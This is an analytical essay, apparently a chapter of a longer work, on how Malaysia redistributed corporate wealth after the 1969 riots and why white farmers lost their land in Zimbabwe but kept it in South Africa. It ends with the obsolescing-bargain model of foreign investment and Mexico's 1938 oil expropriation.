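### Elections or changes of regime?

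A change of regime seems more dangerous than elections themselves. Cederman, Gleditsch and Hug (2013), in *Elections and Ethnic Civil War*, found that ethnic civil wars were more likely to break out after a country's first or second election following a period without elections. They also found that competitive elections strongly reduced the risk of conflict over control of the government. They studied wars, which small trading minorities rarely fight, but politicians in a new democracy have the same reasons to stir up ethnic hatred against people who can't fight back.

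Garrity's high figure for anocracies is weaker evidence for this, because an anocracy isn't necessarily in transition. Some countries remain partly democratic for decades.

Transitions can't explain every seizure, because Peru's generals and Amin took property when they were firmly in charge and no election was coming. Like the Estonian assembly, they didn't need the owners and nobody could stop them. Elections reduce this danger if they come with courts, rival parties and other checks, but they may increase it if a united majority wins complete control. Malaysia, which held elections and had a large Chinese minority, redistributed wealth after 1969 without expelling the Chinese.

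A dictator's friendship can protect a rich minority for a long time, as Suharto's did. But it also gives his enemies a reason to hate the minority, and the protection ends when he falls. By the time Suharto fell, the tycoons had money abroad. Shops were the easiest property to burn, though shopkeepers had gained much less from his rule than the tycoons had.

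## How did Malaysia redistribute wealth without expelling its Chinese minority?

In May 1969 Malaysia had a poor majority and a richer Chinese minority, and a deadly riot broke out just after an election, roughly as Amy Chua's theory predicts. Over the next twenty years the government moved a large part of the country's corporate wealth to the majority without expelling the Chinese, whose share of company ownership also rose, according to official figures.

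### Before the riots

In the 1960s about half the people of the Malay Peninsula, where most Malaysians live, were Malay, almost 40% were Chinese and 10% were Indian. Many Malays blamed their poverty on the Chinese, but foreigners, mainly British, owned most of the big companies. Heng (1996), in *Chinese Responses to Malay Hegemony in Peninsular Malaysia 1957-96*, reports that in 1970 foreigners held 63.3% of company shares, non-Malays (mainly Chinese) 32.3% and Malays 2.4%. Most Chinese were wage earners or small shopkeepers.

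Before independence in 1957, the main Malay party, UMNO, and its Chinese ally, the MCA, made a bargain. People born in the country would become citizens whatever their ethnicity. In return, the MCA accepted Islam as the state religion, Malay as the only national language and special rights for Malays. At the MCA's insistence, the constitution barred Parliament from restricting business or trade solely to reserve it for Malays. It also required adequate compensation whenever the state took property.

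UMNO had wanted to go further, proposing in 1955 that only state-owned cooperatives should process, transport and market Malay farmers' crops. This would have closed many Chinese firms by law. The MCA talked UMNO out of it by pointing out that foreigners owned most of the wealth and that the alliance needed Chinese votes. The MCA also paid most of the alliance's election costs. In 1963, after the agriculture minister moved against Chinese rice millers, the Chinese finance minister, Tan Siew Sin, persuaded the prime minister to dismiss him.

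The government did little for Malays, and the income gap between them and the Chinese grew. The average Chinese household earned 1.9 times as much as the average Malay household in 1957 and 2.3 times as much in 1970.

In the 1969 election the ruling coalition kept its majority in Parliament with less than half the vote. Opposition supporters paraded through Kuala Lumpur, UMNO activists held a counter-demonstration on 13 May, and several days of rioting followed. The official death toll was 178, though other sources suggested this was too low. About 6,000 people, roughly 90% of them Chinese, lost their homes and belongings. The government suspended Parliament for 20 months, and Abdul Razak, the deputy prime minister, soon became prime minister. Malays controlled the army and police, so his government could have taken far more from the Chinese than it did. Heng thinks the Chinese learned from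 the riots that they could not win a showdown.

### The New Economic Policy

Razak's government launched the New Economic Policy (NEP) in 1971. It aimed to reduce poverty among all ethnic groups and to end the link between a person's ethnicity and job. In practice the second aim meant helping the Bumiputera, the official term for Malays and other indigenous peoples. The government wanted them to own 30% of company shares by 1990, with 40% for other Malaysians and 30% for foreigners.

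Lee Hwok Aun (2021) notes that the original 1971 policy set only the goal of making Bumiputera "full partners" in the economy, and that a later plan added the 30% target. Tan Siew Sin reportedly blocked harsher measures while he was finance minister. He retired in 1974, and the next year the government passed the Industrial Coordination Act and used its manufacturing licences to make firms reserve 30% of their shares for Bumiputera investors. Companies that wanted to list on the stock exchange faced similar rules.

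How much this cost the existing owners depended on the share price. Suppose a family owns all 100 shares of a company worth 100. To give new investors 30%, it has to issue about 43 new shares. If the investors pay the full price of 1 per share, the company is then worth 143 and the family's 70% is still worth 100. If they pay half price, the company is worth about 121 and the family's stake about 85. This 15% loss is a partial expropriation, because the family didn't freely consent to it. But if the company's value grows by 7% a year, the family's stake is worth more than 100 again within three years.

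Few Malays had the money to buy many shares, so the government set up public bodies to buy shares for them. It planned for these bodies to hold 22.6% of all shares and for individual Malays to hold 7.4%. The best known is Permodalan Nasional Berhad (PNB), an investment company founded in 1978, which bought large firms and sold units in them to ordinary Bumiputera through a trust fund. Taxes and oil revenue paid for much of this, so Chinese taxpayers helped fund it.

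PNB's most famous purchase was Guthrie, a British company with huge rubber and oil palm estates in Malaysia. On the morning of 7 September 1981, PNB's brokers bought enough shares on the London stock exchange to give it control within hours. The shareholders chose to sell at the price PNB offered, so this was not an expropriation, though some people in London called it nationalization by the back door.

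The government also favoured Bumiputera in public jobs, contracts, scholarships and university admissions. The Bumiputera share of places at local universities rose from 40% in 1970 to 67% in 1985, according to *The New Economic Policy and Interethnic Relations in Malaysia* (Jomo, 2004).

### Redistribution out of growth

The Government of Malaysia's *Dasar Pembangunan Baru* (1991), a chapter of its plan for the 1990s, explains that the NEP depended on rapid growth so that no group would feel "a sense of loss or deprivation". If total wealth grows, an owner can hold a smaller share of it and still end up richer.

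The original plan assumed that the economy would grow by 8% a year. If share capital grew as fast, it would rise from 100 to 466 in twenty years. Foreigners' holdings would fall from 63.3% to 30% of the total, but their value would rise from 63 to 140. Without growth, foreigners would have had to give up more than half of what they owned. Total share capital would have had to grow by about 3.8% a year for their holdings to keep the same value.

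Share capital grew by 16.3% a year, partly because of inflation. The table uses the official shares and sets the 1970 total at 100.

| Owners | Share in 1970 | Target for 1990 | Share in 1990 | Value in 1970 | Value in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera | 2.4% | 30% | 20.3% | 2.4 | 420 |
| Other Malaysians, mainly Chinese | 32.3% | 40% | 46.2% | 32 | 950 |
| Foreigners | 63.3% | 30% | 25.1% | 63 | 510 |
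| Unknown (held through nominee companies) | 2.0% | none | 8.4% | 2 | 170 |

The value of foreign holdings rose about eightfold between 1970 and 1990, a large gain even after inflation, though many of the foreign owners had changed. Chinese holdings grew both in value and as a share of the total. Bumiputera holdings grew the most proportionally, but their share was still almost ten percentage points below the target.

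Average household incomes on the peninsula also rose for both groups between 1970 and 1987, by about 120% for Bumiputera and 60% for Chinese after inflation. The Chinese share of doctors, lawyers, engineers and similar professionals fell from 63.5% in 1980 to 55.9% in 1990, but the number of Chinese professionals more than doubled.

University places were harder to share in this way. A Chinese student rejected because of a quota gained nothing from the growth of the stock market. Lee (2022) criticizes the government for relying too much on growth and for promising that no group would feel deprived, which it could not guarantee.

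The official poverty rate on the peninsula fell from 49.3% in 1970 to 15% in 1990, or about 17% by other official figures. Jomo doubts that these figures are fully comparable, because the government lowered the poverty line by about 8% in real terms between 1970 and 1987. He also notes that poverty fell fast in Thailand and Indonesia, which had no similar programme. Ravallion (2019), in *Ethnic Inequality and Poverty in Malaysia Since 1969*, finds that the narrowing gap between ethnic groups helped to reduce poverty, but that general growth helped more. In a summary for VoxEU, he writes that he sees no sign that the policy slowed growth in average household income.

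### How much did the Bumiputera own?

Official statistics put the Bumiputera share of company ownership at about 19% in 1988, but that figure depends heavily on the counting method. Jomo collects several estimates.

| Method | Bumiputera share |
|---|---|
| Official figure for 1988, using the shares' original issue price | 19.4% |
| The same, leaving out shares whose owners' ethnicity is unknown | 24.7% |
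| Listed companies only, 1988, using the original issue price | 29.4% |
| Listed companies only, March 1989, using the market price | 34.5% |

Valuing shares at market price gives a higher figure for Bumiputera ownership because Bumiputera tended to own shares in big, successful companies. Market price is the better measure of what shares are worth, but listed companies are only part of the economy. None of these figures covers land, houses or most family businesses.

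The official figures also leave out shares that the government owns. This hardly mattered in 1970, when the government held 0.5% of all shares, but Lee cites a report that companies under government control later made up about 40% of the stock market. In 2006 a Malaysian think tank counted 70% of the government's shares as Bumiputera-owned and concluded that the target had been met. Whether to count them is partly a political question, since a Malay farmer can't sell his part of a state company, but the ministers who run it are mostly Malay.

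Politicians have a reason to prefer the low figure, because they cite the missed target to argue for keeping the preferences. They seldom mention that Bumiputera individuals, as distinct from public bodies, had passed their own target of 7.4% by 1985.

### Who paid and who gained

Many Malays who received licences or contracts had little capital or experience, so they formed partnerships with Chinese businessmen who had both but couldn't get the licences. Malaysians call these "Ali Baba" deals. Ali, the Malay partner, obtains the licence and takes a fee or a share of the profits, and Baba, the Chinese partner, runs the business. People who know the trade therefore still run the firm, unlike the shops that Amin gave to soldiers. But Ali may learn little about business, and customers or taxpayers probably cover part of his fee.

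The gains were also very unequal. More than two million Bumiputera had joined PNB's trust fund by the late 1980s, but most had invested 500 ringgit or less, while about 1.3% of those eligible owned 75% of the units. When the government began selling state companies in the 1980s, its leaders largely decided who could buy them, and people with political connections did well. Ownership didn't always bring control. Economic History Malaysia's *Scaling the heights of corporate Malaysia* reports that in 2010 no Malay individual was the controlling owner of any of the 20 largest listed companies.

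State enterprises wasted a lot of money. Accounts from 1987 showed that 562 of them had losses totalling 7.5 billion ringgit, while another 446 had profits of 5.6 billion.

Some Chinese owners responded to the Industrial Coordination Act by investing less or sending money abroad, and others kept their firms small to avoid the rules. Jomo mentions the capital flight but doesn't estimate its size, and high interest rates abroad also attracted money. Many Chinese also emigrated. About a million Malaysians lived abroad by 2010, and most of those in Singapore, the main destination, were ethnic Chinese. Some left because of the NEP's quotas and others for higher wages. Emigration helped reduce the Chinese share of the population, though low birth rates probably mattered more.

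The policy was due to end in 1990 but is still partly in force. The government has dropped or lowered most of the share requirements since the mid-2000s and now talks more about helping Bumiputera build their own firms. The official Bumiputera share of company ownership was down to 16% in 2015, while foreigners held 45%. In August 2024 the government launched PuTERA35, a programme for Bumiputera business that runs to 2035, and preferences continue under the Thirteenth Malaysia Plan for 2026 to 2030.

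### Why the government held back

Growth made restraint easier. Brown argues in *Balancing the Risks of Corrective Surgery* that the Chinese mostly tolerated the NEP while the economy was growing quickly, and that the recession of the mid-1980s brought out their grievances. But growth doesn't fully explain the restraint. It hadn't prevented the riots of 1969, and Uganda's economy had grown fast in the decade before Amin expelled its Asians. And when Malaysia's growth stopped, the government relaxed the ownership rules to attract investment, rather than taking more from the Chinese. The prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, even told foreign investors and the Chinese-language press that the targets were suspended. The government feared that owners would stop investing, which gave the owners some bargaining power.

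Malaysia's Chinese minority was probably too large to expel. Unlike Uganda's tiny Asian minority, the Chinese were more than a third of the peninsula's population. They included miners, plantation workers and mechanics as well as shopkeepers, so removing them would have wrecked the economy. Most were citizens by birth, and no country was ready to take millions of them.

Yet a large minority can also frighten the majority, because it might win power. In 1965 Malaysia's leaders made Singapore leave the federation, largely because its mostly Chinese government was demanding equal political rights for all ethnic groups. This was the closest Malaysia came to expelling a large part of its Chinese population, although Singaporeans kept their homes and businesses. The minority's size can explain why Malaysia didn't expel the rest, but not why the government left them so much property.

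Coalition government explains that better, at least in the early years. Chinese ministers blocked or softened several attacks on Chinese business, and the act of 1975 followed soon after Tan Siew Sin left office. *The Politics of Planning* (Craig 1976) also treats the plan of 1976 as the result of bargaining within the coalition. But the MCA had lost many Chinese voters in 1969, and UMNO later brought other parties into the coalition and drew constituencies that favoured rural Malays. From the mid-1970s, according to Heng, Chinese businessmen found it more useful to deal directly with Malay politicians, royal families and senior officials. Their protection then came to resemble that of factory owners under Díaz in Mexico.

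Foreign owners made the bargain much easier. Between 1970 and 1990 their share of company ownership fell by 38 percentage points, more than twice the 18 points the Bumiputera gained. Without foreign owners, the Chinese would have started with about 93% of the shares, and meeting a 30% Bumiputera target would have cut this by a quarter, to 70%. At 8% growth the Chinese would still have become richer, but they would probably have fought the policy much harder.

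The Bumiputera share also stopped rising around when the foreign share stopped falling. It rose from 12.5% in 1980 to 19.1% in 1985, while the foreign share fell from 42.9% to 26.0%. Over the next five years both hardly changed. To reach 30% by 1990, the government would probably have had to take a lot from Chinese owners, but it let the deadline pass. The recession had also left the public bodies with less money to buy shares, so it's unclear how far the government would have gone if it had had the money to continue.

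## Why did white farmers keep their land in South Africa and lose it in Zimbabwe?

Malaysian companies could bring in new owners by issuing more shares, but governments can't create more farmland in the same way. Land reform takes fields from one person and gives them to another, so economic growth does less to soften the loss.

When white minority rule ended in South Africa and Zimbabwe, white farmers owned most of the best land in both countries. Zimbabwe's white farmers kept most of it for twenty years after independence in 1980, then lost nearly all of it within a few years. South Africa elected its first majority government in 1994, and white farmers there still own most of the commercial farmland.

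### Twenty years of delay in Zimbabwe

In December 1979 Britain brokered an agreement at Lancaster House in London that ended a guerrilla war in Rhodesia, as Zimbabwe was then called. Whites were only about 3% of the population, but they had an army, and the guerrilla leaders accepted terms they disliked. For ten years the new state had to buy land mainly from willing sellers. It could force the sale of underused farms, but only for a full price that the owner could take abroad. Changing these rules early would have required the vote of every member of the lower house, where whites held 20 of the 100 seats for the first seven years.

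Britain paid half the cost of buying land, but reform was slow. In *Zimbabwe’s land reform* (2011), Scoones, Marongwe and colleagues report that about 6,000 large-scale farmers, nearly all of them white, held over 15 million hectares at independence. In 1999 commercial farmers still held about 12 million. By then the government had resettled roughly 70,000 families, fewer than half of the 162,000 it had promised in 1982.

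Zimbabwe's white farmers lost their special legal protection in 1990, when the Lancaster House limits expired, but they did not lose their land until ten years later. A 1992 law allowed the state to force owners to sell at a "fair" price, but the state took little land this way. In 1997 the government listed about 1,500 farms for compulsory purchase, then dropped most of them. When villagers occupied several farms in 1998, officials made them leave.

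### The referendum and the occupations

In September 1999 trade unionists founded the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC), the first party with a real chance of beating President Robert Mugabe's ZANU-PF. Many white farmers gave it money and let it campaign among their workers. In February 2000 Mugabe held a referendum on a draft constitution that would have strengthened his position and let the state take farms without paying for the land. About 55% of voters rejected it, and a parliamentary election was due within months.

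Within weeks, groups led by veterans of the independence war had occupied hundreds of farms. The police mostly stood aside, and ZANU-PF and the army supported the occupiers, who killed several farmers and beat many farm workers. In April Parliament amended the constitution so that Zimbabwe owed farmers compensation only for improvements, such as buildings and dams, and left Britain to pay for the land. ZANU-PF narrowly won the June election, with 62 of the 120 elected seats against 57 for the MDC. In July the government began its Fast Track Land Reform Programme, which made many of the occupations official.

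Late that year the Supreme Court ruled that the government was carrying out the programme unlawfully. Veterans had already stormed the court building, and the government told the chief justice, Anthony Gubbay, that it couldn't guarantee his safety. He retired early, and a court with new judges approved the programme in 2001. A law passed that year protected the occupiers from eviction. In 2005 another constitutional amendment made the listed farms state property and barred courts from hearing owners' challenges to the seizures.

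According to official figures that Scoones and colleagues call rough, Zimbabwe's land reform programme gave new farmers more than 4,500 farms covering 7.6 million hectares, a fifth of the country. About 145,000 households received small farms (A1 plots), and 16,500 received larger commercial farms (A2). By 2010 perhaps 200 white commercial farmers were still farming.

Far more farm workers than farm owners lost their livelihoods. Commercial farms employed roughly 300,000 people before 2000, and perhaps 200,000 of them had lost their jobs by 2003. Many came from families that had migrated from Malawi or Mozambique and had no village in Zimbabwe to return to. Some ended up destitute in camps on the farms where they had worked.

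### Did farming collapse?

Scoones and colleagues accept that output of several important crops fell sharply, but deny that agriculture as a whole collapsed. They compare average harvests from 2001 to 2009 with those of the 1990s.

| Crop | Change from the 1990s average |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | −43% |
| Maize | −31% |
| Wheat | −27% |
| Cotton | +13% |
| Sorghum and millet | +163% |

The averages understate how bad the worst years were. Tobacco, the main export crop, fell from about 237 million kilograms in 2000 to about 49 million in 2008, a drop of almost 80%. The rise in sorghum and millet was also smaller than it looks. If farmers had grown a tenth as much sorghum and millet as maize in the 1990s, the increase would have replaced only about half of the lost maize.

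In Masvingo, a dry province in the south, the researchers followed 400 resettled households at 16 sites. Local farmers ranked their neighbours by the farmers' own criteria for success. About 35% of the households were accumulating animals and equipment and regularly selling crops, and another 21% had successfully combined farming with other work. The rest were struggling or giving up. Many households cleared fields, bought cattle and built homes without legal title, holding only a permit or, at some sites, nothing in writing.

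Mugabe's friends had not taken most of the land in these places either. About half of the settlers came from nearby villages and another 18% came from towns. Most of them had had poor land or badly paid work. Scoones and colleagues put well-connected elites at around 5% of households, but this is not their share of the land, because farm sizes varied widely. An A1 village plot had about 5 hectares of arable land, while the largest farms in Masvingo averaged over 2,000 hectares and often went to politically connected people around the 2008 election.

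Masvingo is a poor guide to the districts that had produced most of the tobacco. Its land had been mainly cattle ranches with few workers, so putting hundreds of families on a ranch could easily raise its output. On the Highveld around Harare, the new owners took over farms with irrigation, expensive machinery and large workforces, and Scoones and colleagues agree that this kind of farming collapsed. Land reform helped many poor families but also destroyed the country's most productive farms, and during the first decade the losses were much larger than the gains in money terms.

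### Drought, lost collateral and printed money

Zimbabwe's government blamed drought for the fall in output, but drought can explain only some of the terrible years. It can't explain a decade of low tobacco and wheat output. The rains failed badly in 2001–02 and again later in the decade, and the loss of irrigation equipment made dry years worse. But the drought of 1991–92 was more severe, cutting the maize harvest by about three quarters, and the harvest recovered fully the next year.

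Lost collateral is a better explanation for part of the decline. Commercial farmers had borrowed every season to buy seed, fertilizer and fuel, using their title deeds as security. Once the state owned the land, banks couldn't seize and sell a farm if its occupant failed to repay, so they lent much less. Less lending should have hurt tobacco and irrigated wheat, which are expensive to plant, more than millet, which is cheap. It should also have hurt cotton less, because cotton companies lent farmers supplies in return for the crop. The table fits these predictions fairly well. Tobacco merchants later lent to small farmers under similar contracts, and by 2023 the tobacco harvest had reached a record of nearly 300 million kilograms, although most growers still had no title deeds.

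The central bank also did great damage. It printed money to pay the government's bills, and by November 2008 prices were doubling about once a day. Tobacco growers had to exchange much of their foreign earnings at an official rate far below what the money was worth, which acted as a heavy tax on exports. Hyperinflation can't explain the first and largest fall in tobacco, because output had dropped by about two thirds by 2003, well before prices were rising nearly that fast. But after Zimbabwe replaced its currency with the US dollar in early 2009, the economy grew quickly for the next few years, even though white farmers didn't get their land back.

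However, the land seizures contributed to inflation. They cut exports and tax revenue and frightened off lenders, which gave the government more reason to print money. But the government had begun overspending earlier, with large payments to war veterans in 1997 and a war in Congo from 1998. The seizures probably explain most of the early losses in tobacco and wheat, and bad monetary policy explains much of the later collapse in the wider economy. No one has separated the two effects precisely.

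### A court ruling without a government behind it

After Zimbabwe closed its courts to him, Mike Campbell, a white farmer, took his case to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional organization that then had 15 member states. In November 2008 the tribunal ruled for him and 78 other farmers. It held that Zimbabwe had denied them access to the courts and discriminated against them on the basis of race, and that it owed them fair compensation.

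Zimbabwe ignored the ruling. Men had already abducted and beaten Campbell, and in 2009 fire destroyed his house. Instead of punishing Zimbabwe, the region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and later decided that individuals could no longer bring cases to it. South African courts, however, allowed the farmers to have a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean state auctioned to cover legal costs.

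Mugabe lost power in 2017, and his successor, Emmerson Mnangagwa, wanted foreign loans. In July 2020 the government signed a deed promising white farmers $3.5 billion for improvements to their farms but nothing for the land itself. The first payment was $1 million (Rukuni 2021, *Zimbabwe starts paying white farmers*), and the government asked for more time to pay the rest. Under the present terms, farmers get 1% of their claim in cash and 99% in bonds, which pay 2% interest and mature in two to ten years.

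Zimbabwean officials have given different figures for how much compensation they have paid white farmers. In September 2026 they reported $508 million in bonds and $12.6 million in cash for 623 farmers, according to ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026). Two weeks later the finance minister put the total at $820 million without explaining the increase, as Infobae's *Zimbabue indemniza a granjeros blancos por las tierras que les expropió Mugabe* (2026) noted.

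Both figures overstate what farmers have received, because the bonds are worth much less than their face value. Zimbabwe has failed to pay foreign creditors since 1999, and an investor who wanted a 12% return for lending to it would pay about 43 cents on the dollar for a ten-year bond and 83 cents for a two-year one. The cash came to about $20,000 per farmer.

Foreign owners covered by investment treaties did better. *Zimbabwe allocates further US$30 million*, in The Zimbabwe Mail, puts the approved claims on 93 of these farms at $130.5 million, covering both land and improvements. By August 2026 the government had paid $40 million of this, an average of about $430,000 per farm. The farms aren't strictly comparable, but having a treaty with the owner's home country, such as the Netherlands or Switzerland, seems to have helped a great deal.

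### What each side could threaten in South Africa

When President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC) and released its leader, Nelson Mandela, in February 1990, neither side could win outright. De Klerk's government controlled the army, the police and the civil service. Whites owned almost all of the large companies, and many whites could emigrate or move their money abroad. Viljoen, a retired general, said he could raise a large force of armed Afrikaners, the descendants of mostly Dutch settlers.

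The ANC couldn't defeat the army, but it could call strikes that stopped much of the economy, as it did in August 1992, and urge foreign governments to keep their sanctions. Political violence killed about 14,000 people during the four years of negotiation, which showed both sides what might happen if the talks failed.

Whites would have to hand over the army before they could see whether the ANC kept its promises. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a leading communist allied with the ANC, proposed "sunset clauses", which would protect the old elite for a limited time. The ANC agreed to share power for five years with any party that won enough votes, and to protect the jobs and pensions of white officials. These promises reassured the people who could most easily have staged a coup. After the 1994 election de Klerk became a deputy president, though his party left the government in 1996.

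The property clause had no such expiry date. Section 25 of the 1996 constitution lets the state expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest, which explicitly includes land reform. The state must pay "just and equitable" compensation. Market value is one consideration, along with how the owner acquired and uses the property and how much the state has subsidized it. The section also entitles people who lost land under racist laws after June 1913 to get it back or receive something for it. Changing the section requires the support of two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

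Both sides had reason to defend the clause. It bars the government from simply seizing farmers' land, and it gives black South Africans a constitutional right to land reform. It also protects township houses in the same words as wheat farms.

### Provinces as a check on taxes

The ANC could have won every national election and taxed the white minority heavily without touching section 25. Inman and Rubinfeld (2013), in *Understanding the Democratic Transition in South Africa*, argue that the federal structure discouraged it from doing so. The national government, elected by the poor majority, sets the main taxes. But provinces run the schools and hospitals, and a party supported by the old elite could expect to govern at least one province.

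Inman and Rubinfeld call the result a "hostage game". If the national government taxes the elite too heavily, the elite's province can spend less effort and money on services for its poor residents, whom the ANC wants to help. Each side can hurt the other, so both may do better if the government keeps taxes moderate and the province provides good services in return.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that moderate taxes and good services are worth 10 a year to the majority. If the government suddenly imposes the highest tax it can, the majority gets 16 in the first year, before the province responds. After that, the majority gets 9.5 a year, because the extra revenue doesn't quite make up for worse schools and clinics.

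| What the majority does | Value at a discount factor of 0.96 | Value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps taxes moderate | 250 | 100 |
| Imposes the highest tax | 244 | 101.5 |

Taxes stay moderate only as long as the majority is patient, so Inman and Rubinfeld warn that the arrangement depends on that patience and on how much redistribution the majority demands. A long period of high unemployment could destroy the arrangement.

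In a summary for Oxford University Press's blog, Inman and Rubinfeld write that both the elite and the majority are better off on average than they might have been if apartheid had continued. That is probably true, but almost any peaceful democracy would have been better than continued apartheid, so it isn't much evidence for this mechanism. The threat also looks rather weak, because de Klerk's party won only the Western Cape in 1994, a province with about a tenth of the population, and provinces get almost all their money from the national government.

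A simpler explanation of why taxes stayed moderate is that the ANC needed investment and rich South Africans could invest elsewhere. Several of the country's largest companies moved their main stock market listings to London in the late 1990s.

Provinces also restrain the national government by taking it to court. In September 2026 the Constitutional Court struck down a national law on public procurement after a challenge by the Western Cape, which the Democratic Alliance (DA), the second-largest party in Parliament, has governed since 2009. The DA's *DA Government Wins Major Constitutional Victory for South Africans* celebrates the ruling as a defence of competition and local control. The challenge worked without harming clinics because the national government was expected to obey judges.

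### Land reform under section 25

In 1994 the ANC planned to transfer 30% of white-owned farmland within five years. It later moved the deadline to 2014 and missed that too. By the late 2010s government programmes had transferred somewhat under 10%, though black South Africans had also bought farms privately. A government audit in 2017 found that whites, then about 8% of the population, owned 72% of the farmland that belonged to individuals.

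A panel led by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded in 2017 that corruption, weak administration and small budgets had slowed land reform more than the constitution had. Land reform usually received less than 1% of government spending. The state also kept the title to many of the farms it bought and leased them out, which left the new farmers with little security and let officials hand out leases as favours.

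The slow pace nevertheless gave politicians an issue to campaign on. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a radical party founded in 2013, demanded expropriation without compensation, and in late 2017 the ANC adopted a version of that policy. An amendment to section 25 failed in December 2021 because it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The DA opposed it because it went too far, and the EFF because it didn't go far enough.

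The ANC then turned to ordinary legislation. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed a new Expropriation Act in January 2025, replacing one from 1975. Its most disputed clause lets the state pay nothing for land where that would be just and equitable. The examples it gives include abandoned land and land held only in the hope that its price will rise. An owner can still ask a court to decide what is just.

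The DA, the Afrikaner organization AfriForum and the Institute of Race Relations, a liberal think tank, challenged the Act in the Western Cape High Court, which heard arguments in August 2026. They argue that Parliament didn't follow the required procedure and that "nil compensation" contradicts section 25, according to Briefly News' *DA, AfriForum and IRR Return to Western Cape High Court*. Ramaphosa's lawyers replied that the constitution already lets judges set fair compensation at zero. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. In The Citizen's *High Court showdown* (2026), AfriForum's chief executive cites Zimbabwe as a warning that seizing farms also ruins people who own no land.

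Meanwhile, the courts have kept protecting owners. Judges had ordered the city of Tshwane, which includes Pretoria, to rehouse people who were occupying a piece of land, but the city tried to expropriate the land instead. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled that the city had no lawful authority to do so, according to Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* (2026).

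The strongest foreign reaction came from the United States. In February 2025 President Donald Trump claimed the Act was meant to take Afrikaners' farms without compensation. He cut off most aid to South Africa and offered Afrikaners resettlement as refugees. The South African government had not yet used the Act to take any farms. American pressure may make it more cautious about using the nil compensation clause, but that pressure can't explain why white farmers had kept their land for the previous thirty years.

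### Which differences mattered most

Whites in both countries negotiated while they still controlled an army. That helps to explain why both settlements protected property, but not why the protection lasted longer in South Africa, where whites have not controlled the army since 1994. Whites did, however, remain much more important as voters and taxpayers in South Africa than in Zimbabwe. They made up more than a tenth of South Africa's population in 1994, while their share of Zimbabwe's had fallen to less than 1% by 2000.

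Zimbabwe needed its white farmers more than South Africa did, yet they still lost their land. In the late 1990s agriculture produced about a sixth of Zimbabwe's national income and much of its exports, compared with only about a twentieth of national income in South Africa. Economic usefulness therefore doesn't explain why South Africa's farmers were safer. It hadn't protected Uganda's Asian traders from losing their shops either.

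White farmers in South Africa probably kept their land because most of the country's wealth was in mines, banks and factories, whose owners could invest abroad if they thought their property would be seized next. The ANC drew most of its tax revenue from these businesses, and many of its leaders acquired shares in them. Many of its voters also lived in towns and wanted jobs and houses more than farmland. Zimbabwe had fewer banks and factories, and a larger share of its people depended on land.

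Independent courts alone do not explain the difference, because Zimbabwe's judges also ruled for the farmers. The government replaced the judges, and neither the army nor the ruling party tried to stop it. South African governments have usually obeyed rulings against them. For most of this period the ANC was winning elections easily, so obeying a judge never threatened its power.

The timing in Zimbabwe suggests that political danger was the immediate cause. Mugabe had left the farms alone for twenty years, even though the law let him take them for ten of those years, and in 1998 he had sent occupiers home. In 2000, after the farmers and their workers had helped to defeat him and with an election approaching, he let the occupiers stay. The occupations broke up the farm workers as a bloc of opposition voters and gave ZANU-PF land to hand out. This fits Michael Albertus's argument that rulers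 seize land to weaken rivals when nobody can stop them. But thousands of poor families joined the occupations for their own reasons, so Mugabe didn't invent the demand for land.

South Africa faced a milder version of this test in 2024, when the ANC's vote fell to 40%. The ANC could have allied with the EFF and the party of its former leader Jacob Zuma, both of which wanted to take land without compensation. Together the three parties would have held 256 of the 400 seats, 11 fewer than they needed to change section 25. The ANC instead formed a coalition with the DA, the party that most white voters support. White farmers therefore had allies in the cabinet when Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act, and the DA challenged the act in court without leaving the government.

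## What protected foreign owners of oil, mines and plantations?

Zimbabwe paid Dutch and Swiss farm owners much more than its own citizens, apparently because it had signed treaties with their governments. Few such treaties existed before the 1960s, so foreign companies that owned oilfields, mines and plantations had to rely on other protection. Their home governments might punish a seizure. The host country might lack the engineers to run the business, or be unable to find other buyers for its output.

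### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon argued that foreign investors lose their leverage once they have built something they can't move, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes this as the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

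Suppose a company can build a copper mine for 1,000, and the mine will earn 200 a year before tax. The company wants a return of 12%, so it must keep 120 a year. The government can tax it at most 80, or the company will build somewhere else. Once the mine exists, most of the 1,000 is in tunnels and foundations. If the company can get only 100 by selling its movable equipment, it does better to stay as long as it keeps 12% of that, or 12 a year. The government can now take up to 188.

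Whether the government should seize the mine depends on how well it could run it. If its own engineers are as good as the company's, it would earn 200 a year, slightly more than it would get from the highest tax. It might earn only 40 if the company alone makes the spare parts or owns the only smelter that can process the ore. In that case, if the two sides fail to agree, the government would get 40 a year and the company would have only some used equipment. They therefore have to bargain, and the original tax of 80 might remain in place. The company also regains some leverage whenever the mine needs new investment, because it can refuse to provide it.

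Investors can anticipate this. If they see a 5% chance each year of losing the mine without payment, they will want a return of about 17% instead of 12%, and the most the government can tax falls from 80 to 30. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, uses similar reasoning to explain why countries that had recently expropriated foreigners had 35% of their foreign investment in natural resources, compared with 16% in other countries, though their economies depended no more on resources. In Hajzler's model, risky governments offer mineral rights cheaply to compensate investors for the risk. Venezuela nationalized its oil in 1976, invited foreign companies back in the 1990s with royalties as low as 1% of revenue, then accused them of robbery and seized their assets again.

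### Mexico, Iran and Guatemala

In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas of Mexico expropriated the main foreign oil companies after they defied a court ruling on their workers' pay. The largest belonged to the Shell group, and most of the others were American. The companies boycotted Mexican oil. The United States accepted Mexico's right to take the companies if it paid for them, but ended a special arrangement for buying Mexican silver. Britain protested so sharply that Mexico broke off diplomatic relations.

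Mexico sold some oil to Germany and Italy and used much of the rest at home. As war approached, President Roosevelt put good relations with Mexico ahead of helping Standard Oil. The American companies eventually received a little over $30 million before interest, and Shell's company $81 million plus interest in 1947. The companies had asked for several times as much, largely because their claims included oil still in the ground, which Mexico said had never been theirs.

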